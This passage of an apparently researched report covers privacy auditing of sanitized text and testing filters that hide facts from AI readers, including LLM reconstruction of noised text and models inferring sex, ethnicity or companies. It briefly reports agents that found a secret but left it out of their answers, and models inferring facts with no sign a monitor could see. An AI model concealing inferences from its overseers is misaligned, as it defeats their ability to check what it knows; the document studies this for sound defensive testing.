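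The guarantee also limits how often the list leaves out the right person, whereas a data holder wants to limit how often the attacker succeeds. A weak attacker produces long lists, which make the text look safe. In the table, the search clues made the keyword attack worse, and the median set grew from 1 to 20 even though the judgments hadn't changed. For the fictional descriptions, adding clues from GPT-5 changed none of the reported figures. This suggests the clues never affected the search, which an auditor should check before concluding that a strong model had failed.

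Set size also depends on the chosen confidence level. In a version of the judgments with quasi-identifiers also hidden, the keyword attack's median set contained 19 people at 99% confidence, 4 at 95% and 1 at 90%. An auditor should report the confidence level and the first-guess rate next to any set size. The set includes only people in the attacker's pool, unlike the population estimates in RAT-Bench.

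### What breaks the conformal guarantee

The calibration documents and the new ones must come from the same process, with the same attacker. Huang and colleagues deliberately broke this condition. In a test on blog authors, they calibrated an attacker that had ten earlier posts by each author, then gave it only one post per author. The share of sets containing the right author fell from 94% to 83.5%. On the court judgments, it fell from 96.5% to 92.3% when they calibrated on one sanitized version and tested on another.

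The guarantee also weakens if the right person may be missing from the pool. If that happens with probability ρ, the set contains the right person with probability at least (1 − ρ)(1 − α). To save time, Huang and colleagues shortened the pool of fictional people to 50 candidates per document. The shorter pool left out the right person for 16% of documents, and only 84% of the sets contained the right person.

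In these tests, the change made the right person harder to find. A stronger attacker would cause a more dangerous problem, which the coverage figure would not reveal. The old list would still contain the right person about 95% of the time, but the new attacker might narrow its 170 names to three, so the holder would greatly overestimate how well the person was hidden.

Huang and colleagues recommend testing several plausible attackers and recalibrating whenever the model, its instructions, its background information or the sanitizer changes. Their approach doesn't protect against attacks nobody has anticipated.

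### Differential privacy and its budget

Differential privacy limits what an attacker can learn from a randomized sanitizer, whatever model the attacker uses. In its local form, which suits text that users sanitize themselves, a sanitizer M has a privacy budget of ε if, for any two inputs x and x′ and any output z,

Pr[M(x) = z] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[M(x′) = z]

Here exp(ε) is 2.718 raised to the power ε. A smaller budget gives stronger protection.

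Suppose the sanitizer replaces single words at random, and the output is "Dunmere". With ε = 1, Elmsworth is at most 2.7 times as likely as any other word to produce that output. An attacker who had thought the original was equally likely to be Elmsworth or one other town can be at most 73% sure, after seeing the output, that it was Elmsworth. The limit rises to 95% with ε = 3, and to 99.9994% with ε = 12.

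Privacy budgets add up over a passage. *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* (Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues, 2025) calculates the totals for three collections of text.

| Text | Average words | Total at ε = 1 per word | Total at ε = 3 per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 77 | 77 | 231 |
| Yelp reviews | 209 | 208 | 625 |
| Mental-health blog posts | 305 | 304 | 914 |

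A total of 208 lets the attacker's odds change by a factor of about 10⁹⁰, which is effectively no limit. The total matters because a secret rarely affects only one word. Ruth Calder's job might influence dozens of words in a long message, and each can multiply the attacker's odds. To keep the total at 1 for an average Yelp review, the sanitizer would have to use about 0.005 per word, and its replacements would be almost random.

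Many tools for text use a looser version called metric differential privacy, in which the exponent is ε multiplied by the distance between the two words. This makes words with similar meanings harder to tell apart than unrelated words. Tools measure distance differently, so the same ε can produce very different amounts of noise. For example, Meisenbacher and colleagues used ε values of 1 to 20 per word for one tool and 0.1 to 2 for another, following the papers that introduced those tools.

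### What the budget does and does not limit

The privacy budget limits how much the sanitizer's output can shift an attacker's beliefs about whatever unit the sanitizer protects. That limit holds against attackers with any amount of computing power, including future models. Further processing of the output can't weaken the limit unless it uses the original text.

A formal guarantee does not limit what the attacker already knew or can find elsewhere. An attacker who was 99% sure of Calder's town before reading the message may be just as sure afterwards. A guarantee for each word is much weaker than one for the whole document. Privacy loss also adds up across documents, so a person who writes fifty of them uses fifty privacy budgets.

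The guarantee doesn't cover anything the tool leaves unchanged, and some tools add noise only to the words they consider sensitive. Tools that replace words one for one also reveal the length of the original.

### Attacks that restore noised words

*On the Vulnerability of Text Sanitization* derives the best possible attack on word-by-word noise. The attacker knows how common each word is and how likely the sanitizer is to turn one word into another, which developers often make public. For each noised word y, the attacker picks the original x with the highest value of

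Pr(y | x) × Pr(x)

Suppose the noised word is "film". "Movie" makes up 50 of every 10,000 words and becomes "film" 10% of the time, while "flick" makes up one in 10,000 and becomes "film" 20% of the time. Multiplying each word's frequency by its chance of becoming "film" gives 0.0005 for "movie" and 0.00002 for "flick", so the attacker picks "movie". On average, no attacker who treats each word separately can do better.

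A stronger version also considers the surrounding noised words. *On the Vulnerability of Text Sanitization* estimates their effect with a small language model because an exact calculation would be impractical. On film reviews with ε = 4, the estimated limit on recovery was 52.5% of the words the sanitizer treated as sensitive, compared with 49.9% without context. A practical attack trained on only 1,000 similar sentences restored 50.3%.

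So an attacker can come very close to the estimated limit with few resources. But the limit with context is only an approximation, and a better language model might exceed it.

Pang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction of Differentially Private Text Sanitization via Large Language Models*, had language models restore whole passages. They added noise to 284 short Wikipedia texts and asked each model for the original. These are the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the two best models:

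| ε per word | Passages with at least one detail restored | Share of removed details restored |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 94% | 56% |
| 8 | 77% | 27% |
| 4 | 9% | 1% |

Pang and colleagues report the 94% as their success rate, but they count a passage as a success even if the model restored only one name, date or similar detail. The last column better measures how much the attack recovered.

These texts were chosen because the models had probably trained on them. In one passage about the 2014 Eurovision Song Contest, the noise left "eurovision" and "2014" in place, so a model could supply the host city and the previous winner from its training data. Results on such texts are a poor guide to how well noise would protect a private letter, which a model probably hasn't trained on.

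Memory may not explain everything, however. Pang and colleagues also trained a much smaller model, OPT-6.7B, to turn noised text back into the original. With ε = 12, it restored 19% of the removed details in Wikipedia passages from its training data and 18% in passages it had not seen. The two sets differ in other ways, but the similar rates suggest that the surviving words and the pattern of the noise help a model recover details even when it has not memorized the passage.

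Even a text that hides almost nothing can have a formal guarantee. Another sanitizer in the study adds randomness while a model paraphrases the whole passage, and its privacy budget grows with the length of the output. Its paraphrase of the Eurovision passage still named the host city, the winning singer and the song.

### When reconstruction improves privacy

Whoever publishes a text can first use the same kind of attack to repair it. Meisenbacher and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini three pairs of noised and original texts and had it reconstruct the rest. They then trained a classifier to identify each text's author.

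The effect depended on the noise. When Yelp reviews by ten people were heavily noised, the classifier, trained on text treated in the same way, named the right reviewer 73.5% of the time before reconstruction and 25.6% afterwards. Always naming the most prolific reviewer would be right about 17% of the time, so the reconstructed text kept little of the reviewers' style.

Reconstruction had the opposite effect on Enron emails processed with a tool that altered the text less. The score of a classifier trained on the original emails rose from 8.7% to 29.2%. A likely reason is that the model restores an author's wording when enough of it survives, but generates most of the text itself when the noise is heavy.

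Because reconstruction uses only the noised text, it doesn't weaken the formal guarantee. Meisenbacher and colleagues recommend trying several models on the noised text, measuring the privacy and utility of each result, and publishing the best version. That is reasonable for text with heavy noise, but the Enron result shows why the data holder also has to run an attack on the final version.

### The cost in readability

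One Enron email begins "talked to karen. thought we'd do bolinas weekend after your b-day". One tool, at its strictest setting, changed this to "tabloid collingwood mules . privileges voyeur'd ft bolinas studios". GPT-4o mini then turned that into a fluent paragraph about Collingwood fans and vanilla birthday treats. At the tool's loosest setting, the noised email was partly readable but still named Karen, David and Nina.

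Reconstruction reliably made the texts more fluent but not more useful. When Meisenbacher and colleagues trained a classifier to sort the mental-health posts by topic, it was right 71.8% of the time on the originals, 63.4% after heavy noise, and only 53.5% after reconstruction. Fluent text can also mislead human readers more easily than gibberish, because they can't tell which parts the model invented.

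The noise-based method that Li and colleagues compared with AURA shows that ε can be a poor predictor of the results. Its strictest setting, ε = 10 per token, hid everyone but destroyed the useful facts. That setting allows the attacker's odds to change by a factor of 22,000 for every token, so the protection came from the ruined text rather than from the guarantee. When ε rose from 120 to 140, all three agents identified fewer people even though the noise was weaker, probably by chance, since there were only 53 interviews.

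Adding noise to individual characters may preserve more of the ordinary wording. *Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) describes a tool that randomly changes characters before a message leaves the user's computer. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B could then restore many common words, but they restored sensitive terms at close to the rate expected for random words. Phone numbers and unusual names are hard to guess from a few surviving characters. The tool would probably protect Ruth Calder's occupation less well, since "vet" is a common word.

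### What each approach assumes about future attackers

The approaches differ most in what has to stay the same after the holder releases the text.

| Approach | What it limits | What it assumes about future attackers |
|---|---|---|
| A sample of failed attacks | The average success rate on similar texts | They are no better than the attacker in the test and have no additional information |
| Conformal auditing | How often a candidate set misses the right person | They use the same model, instructions, background information and pool |
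| Best word-by-word attack | The average share of noised words restored | They know the word frequencies and the noise, but ignore context |
| Differential privacy | How far the output can shift beliefs about the protected unit | Nothing about their models or computing power, but the total budget must be small enough to matter |

Differential privacy is the only one of these that covers attackers with unknown abilities, but the privacy budgets that leave text readable usually make its guarantee too loose to rely on. For most readable text, the holder therefore has to repeat the test attacks as models improve. This works well if researchers read the text on the holder's own system, because the holder can still withdraw it if one succeeds.

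## Testing a filter that limits what an AI system can see

A percept filter removes or simplifies information before it reaches an AI system. A percept is anything the system takes in, such as a message, a document or a search result. People use these filters when they don't trust the company that runs the system, or when they want the system to make a decision without access to a particular fact.

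A program on a user's computer can strip private details from a request before sending it to a remote chatbot. An employer can delete names, sex and ethnicity from job applications before a model screens them. In both cases the filtered text goes to a language model, which can infer the missing details without any outside attacker.

### What changes when the reader is an AI system

A hospital that publishes notes can't know who will try to re-identify the patients, but someone who installs a filter usually knows which model will read the output and can test the filter with that model as the attacker. This makes the test much more realistic, at least until a different model reads the output. The advantage is weaker for chatbot requests, because the company may store them and analyse them years later with a better model.

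Most of the other differences make filtering harder. An assistant may read hundreds of messages from one person, remember them, and search the web. It can also infer a secret without being asked to, as Claude 4.5 often did in the InferLink tests. A screening model might let an applicant's sex influence its decision without mentioning it. A tester therefore needs to check whether the system can infer the secret and whether the secret affects its decisions.

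The secret may not be about a person. For example, a company may want to hide a planned merger from an assistant its staff use, or a researcher may want to hide the identity of the company in a news story from a trading model. There is no census for counting the mergers that fit a set of clues, so the tester has to list plausible answers and measure how often the reader picks the right one.

### A local model that writes the remote model's prompt

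Li, Raghuram and colleagues (2024), in *PAPILLON*, built a filter for chatbot requests. It works in three steps:

1. A small model on a computer the user trusts reads the request and writes a new prompt without the private details.
2. The remote model answers the new prompt.
3. The local model combines that answer with the original request to write the final response.

In one example, a user wanted an email applying for a processor job in operations at a named company in a named city. The new prompt was a request for a formal email about a processor job in the operations department of "a company".

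The test used 237 real chatbot requests with about three private details each. Leakage is the average share of those details that appear in the new prompt. Quality is the share of responses that a judging model rated at least as good as the chatbot's original response.

| Setup | Quality | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Remote model, original request | 88.2% | 100% |
| Remote model, redacted request | 77.2% | 0% |
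| Local model alone | 81.5% | Nothing sent |
| PAPILLON, first prompts | 71.8% | 17.4% |
| PAPILLON, optimized prompts | 85.5% | 7.5% |

The optimized version kept nearly all of the remote model's quality, but the local model alone did almost as well and sent nothing. The gap of four percentage points is nine or ten requests out of 237, so for many users the safest choice would be not to send the request to the remote model.

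Redaction scores zero by definition, because Li, Raghuram and colleagues had a model redact each request and counted as private only the details it removed. If that model missed a detail, PAPILLON could pass it on without penalty.

The 7.5% figure also excludes inference, because no attacker tried to guess the missing details. It also doesn't measure how many requests leaked something. If the average request exposes 7.5% of its details, at least 7.5% of requests must expose one or more, and the true share is probably higher. The test covered only single requests, but someone looking for work might send fifty about the same job search. The later trial of SurrogateShield included an attacker but was small.

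### Job applications without sex or ethnicity

The best evidence from real applications, now a few years old, comes from *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024). They obtained 801 applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, including transcripts of video interviews. They removed names, pronouns, titles, colleges and other obvious clues, then trained a simple classifier on what remained. It could still predict race and gender quite accurately, though less well than from the full applications. Dialect and previous jobs may have revealed this information. Blinding the applications also made little difference to how GPT-3.5's recommendations compared across groups.

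More recent studies use synthetic CVs, which let researchers control the clues. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies to 100 CVs written for jobs in Singapore. They used F1, an accuracy score from 0 to 1, to measure how well models recovered gender. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.47 with languages alone, 0.77 with activities added, 0.86 with volunteering added too, and 0.98 with all four. No single field accounted for the full result, so an employer who deleted only the most revealing one would still have left quite a lot of information about gender.

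Tan and colleagues removed languages last, after all the other clues. The score for ethnicity was 0.97 with only languages left and 0.13 once they were removed too. They didn't test what the other clues reveal by themselves, so deleting only the languages might not be enough.

In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) gave all 620 of their synthetic CVs the same line about speaking English and varied only the description of interests and community work. Nine models still identified the intended background 75.7% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from choosing at random among the five backgrounds. With explicit clues every model scored 100%, but with faint ones the scores ranged from 8.6% to 69.0%. A tester who used only explicit clues would have thought the models equally good, and one who used only the weakest model would have passed a filter that left faint clues in.

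In both studies, the researchers wrote the clues to signal a particular group, so the rates probably overstate what ordinary CVs reveal.

The evidence on whether models act on these inferences is mixed. Tan and colleagues found that CVs with clues associated with Chinese and Caucasian men tended to get the best results across 18 models. Chen and Xiao found almost no effect on suitability scores, with any common difference from the Anglo CVs below 0.13 points out of 100. They also showed that forcing models to choose between two CVs can create apparent bias. Minority candidates seemed to be selected far less often than Anglo ones, but the gap disappeared when the models could declare a tie. Tan and colleagues allowed ties, so forced choices don't explain their Singapore results. The two studies used different models, clues and jobs, so an employer would have to test its own screening model.

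A filter that rewrites text can also add clues. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had language models write German CVs from profiles that differed only in the applicant's name. They removed the names and neutralized gendered word forms. A classifier that only counted words still identified the gender of the name 82.5% of the time for GPT-4o-mini's CVs and 87.7% for Gemini's, against 50% by chance. The most consistent clue was "Fachkraft", a gender-neutral word for a specialist, which the models used more often for women.

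The study didn't test a filter like PAPILLON's, but the same thing could happen there, because the local model has the secret in its input and its choice of words may depend on it. For ethnicity, however, the classifier did little or no better than chance for either model. This is encouraging, although a language model might detect more than a classifier that counts words.

### Secrets about companies and plans

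In *RedacBench*, Jeon, Kim and Shin (2026) tested whether models can remove from a text whatever a written policy forbids. They collected 514 texts, mostly emails from Enron and from Hillary Clinton's time as US secretary of state, and wrote 187 policies, such as one protecting details of investments. They listed every statement a reader could infer from each text, 8,053 in total, and marked the ones that a policy barred. One statement, from an email about financing an apartment complex, was that the land purchase would close in mid-January.

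The filter receives the text and the policy. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, then judges whether each statement still follows from the filtered text. This gives two scores:

- security = barred statements removed ÷ all barred statements
- utility = allowed statements kept ÷ all allowed statements

| Method | Security | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Masking, range over eleven models | 36–52% | 73–85% |
| One round of adversarial rewriting, GPT-5 | 72.3% | 48.7% |
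| Two rounds, Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.5% | 55.8% |
| Two rounds, GPT-5-mini | 80.9% | 37.6% |
| Redaction by hand, lightest | 62.8% | 85.2% |
| Redaction by hand, heaviest | 72.6% | 57.5% |

The most secure run still left 19% of the barred statements and destroyed most of the permitted ones. The researchers did better by hand, but their most heavily edited version still left over a quarter of the barred statements. Stronger models now available would probably strike a better balance between removing barred statements and keeping permitted ones.

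The absolute scores depend heavily on the judge. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the security score for one set of masked texts rose from 36% to 87%, and its utility score fell from 82% to 37%. Jeon and colleagues explain that stronger models apply stricter criteria for what a text supports. They treat the judge as a realistic attacker, but its instructions prohibit the outside knowledge and guesses that a real reader would use. A stronger attacker should lower the security score, but the stronger judge raised it. The ranking of the methods stayed the same with every judge, so the benchmark is more useful for choosing between filters than for deciding whether to approve one.

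In another experiment, Jeon and colleagues fed a text to the filter a few sentences at a time, as in a conversation. Security fell from 64% to 55%, because some early sentences became sensitive only in light of later ones, after the reader had already seen them. Lighter editing may also account for some of the drop, since utility rose from 53% to 61%.

**Company names.** Finance researchers have a practical reason to hide identifying facts when they test a trading model on old news, because the model may recognize the company and draw on training data about what happened to its shares. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) reports a test with 400 masked sets of company news, each with four similar companies to choose from. Commercial models picked the right company 62% to 74% of the time, while an open-weights model called Laya did so 32% of the time, against a baseline of 28%. The researchers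 had decided beforehand that any score above 40% would be a failure, so the masking passed with Laya but failed with the commercial models.

More thorough filtering may work better. Mullins, of the University of California, San Diego, describes a procedure that masks and paraphrases an article until an independent model no longer recognizes the company. In over 500,000 articles filtered this way, ChatGPT and other models identified the company no more often than chance. When they failed to identify it, a model's reading of the filtered article's sentiment matched that of the original more than 90% of the time. The models that tried to identify the companies were probably weaker than the commercial models in the newer test, so the result needs repeating.

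Filtering only the first prompt is useless if the AI system can use tools to look up what the filter hid. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) describes a trading benchmark that replaces stock names and dates with aliases everywhere, including in the agent's requests for data and the replies, and reshuffles the aliases between episodes. Ten attackers recovered both the stock and the date at most 1.5% of the time. That is a good result, though they could have identified the stock alone more often.

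Other information is harder to remove. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) cites work by Lopez-Lira and colleagues in which masking didn't stop models from recalling past economic figures. In *Can Large Language Models (or Humans) Disentangle Text?*, by Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, classifiers could still detect sentiment in texts that language models had edited to remove it.

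Filters can also remove information the reader needs. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) gives the example of a story reduced to "FIRM.1 announced it will lay off NUMBER.1 employees". The reader can no longer tell that the firm is a retailer close to bankruptcy, where layoffs may signal deeper trouble.

### Facts that a model pieces together in training

A filter can also remove facts from a model's training data, for instance to stop the model from learning how to make a pathogen. Treutlein and colleagues' *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether a model could reconstruct such a fact from indirect evidence. They trained GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements about the distance and direction between known cities and places with invented names, such as "City 50337". City 50337 was Paris, but no statement identified it as Paris, and every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres from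 the place being described.

After training, the models named the hidden cities correctly 56% of the time. They could also answer questions about a city's country and food. The distances were not in the prompt, and the models did not reason in writing, so someone monitoring their output would have seen no sign of the inference before the answer.

The ability was unreliable. GPT-3.5 struggled with more complex mathematical functions, and each city required about 5,000 training examples. Treutlein and colleagues thought that models of the time were unlikely to piece together dangerous knowledge this way. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and both are now old. Later work extends the finding to other kinds of inference. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes models that learned to make risky choices and could then report this tendency, and *Out-of-Context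 Abduction* (2025) studies models that use facts from earlier training to make sense of later data.

This matters for ordinary filters if the provider trains on the filtered requests. A later model might then combine clues that were spread across separate conversations.

### Leakage over many inputs

If each input has a chance p of revealing the secret, and the inputs are independent, the chance that at least one of n inputs reveals it is

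1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a 1% chance per input, 200 inputs give 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

| Chance per input | 10 inputs | 200 inputs | 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 87% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 2% | 10% |

Real inputs are rarely independent. Suppose the filter misses an unusual phrase that 1% of users put in every message. A randomly chosen user's risk is still 1% after 200 messages, but the users who write the phrase are exposed by their first message. If the 200 messages cover only 20 topics and leakage depends entirely on the topic, the risk is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. If no user ever has more than one message leak, the risks add up and reach 100% after 100 messages.

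The formula can also greatly underestimate leakage, because inputs that are harmless separately may reveal the secret together. One exact distance from a known city narrows a hidden city's location to a circle. A second distance usually narrows it to two points, and a third normally identifies which one is correct. A test that gave the attacker one distance at a time would find almost no leakage.

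Weak clues add up in the same way. Suppose a secret has two equally likely values, and each message multiplies the odds of the true value by 1.2. One message raises the reader's confidence from 50% to about 55%. After 25 independent messages, the odds are 1.2²⁵, or about 95 to 1, and the reader is 99% sure. If the messages all repeat one clue, confidence stays near 55%.

Testing whole histories is better than testing single inputs. To show from single inputs that the risk over 200 of them is below 5%, a tester would need to show that the attacker's success rate is under about 0.026% per input. That takes roughly 11,700 trials in which the attacker always fails, and the calculation assumes the inputs are independent. Testing 59 complete histories of 200 inputs each uses almost the same amount of text (11,800 inputs). If the attacker fails on all 59, the 95% upper confidence limit on the risk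 is about 5% per history, whatever the dependence between inputs within each one.

### A test protocol

Researchers have tested some parts of the following protocol on filters. Other parts are inferences from tests on anonymized text.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. State the secret and measure the baseline | Evidence from filters |
| 2. Attack with a model at least as strong as the reader, with the same tools and history | Evidence from filters for the model's strength; mostly inference for tools and long histories |
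| 3. Add positive controls and held-out attackers | Mostly inference |
| 4. Inspect what the reader retrieves as well as what it says | Inference |
| 5. Compute an upper limit | Arithmetic, if the test histories resemble real ones |
| 6. Compare the limit with the harm | Judgement |
| 7. Retest when the reader changes | Evidence from filters |

Suppose Ruth Calder's veterinary practice sends about 200 requests a year to a remote assistant, and a local filter is meant to hide which practice sent them.

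The tester writes the secret as a question with a checkable answer, here "Which practice sent these requests?" The baseline guess should use anything the filter lets through on purpose, such as the region. In the masked news test, random guessing among four companies would have scored 25%, but guessing based on how much news each company generated scored 28%.

The attacker reads a full year of filtered requests in order and is told to name the practice. It can search the web if the assistant can. The tester should use the reader itself as the attacker and, if the provider may keep the requests, also the strongest other model available. For a screening model, the tester should also change the hidden trait in otherwise identical applications, filter them and compare the decisions, with ties allowed.

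**Controls.** The tester should run the same attack on the unfiltered requests as a positive control, and include at least one held-out attacker.

To check for retrieval, the tester should read the reader's searches, stored notes and any visible reasoning. If the reader found the secret but left it out of its answer, as agents often did in the AgentDoxx tests, the filter has failed, because the reader may use the secret later. Even if the secret doesn't appear in these records, the reader may have inferred it, as the hidden-city experiment showed.

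Three identifications in 59 histories from comparable practices would raise the upper limit from 5% to about 13%. Few testers will have 59 real histories, so many will have to use synthetic ones despite their drawbacks.

The acceptable limit on identification depends on the harm it could cause. If 1,000 practices use the filter, a 5% limit means the assistant could identify up to 50 of them. That may be acceptable for appointment reminders but not for reports of animal cruelty. The choice of limit should also account for how much useful information the filter removes, since a filter as destructive as the most secure one in RedacBench would make the assistant nearly useless.

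A new model version, an added search tool, a longer memory or a change to the filter should each trigger a new test. Since the provider can change the model, Calder's practice would need to stay on one version or repeat the test on a schedule. It should also keep the test histories private so that later models can't train on them.
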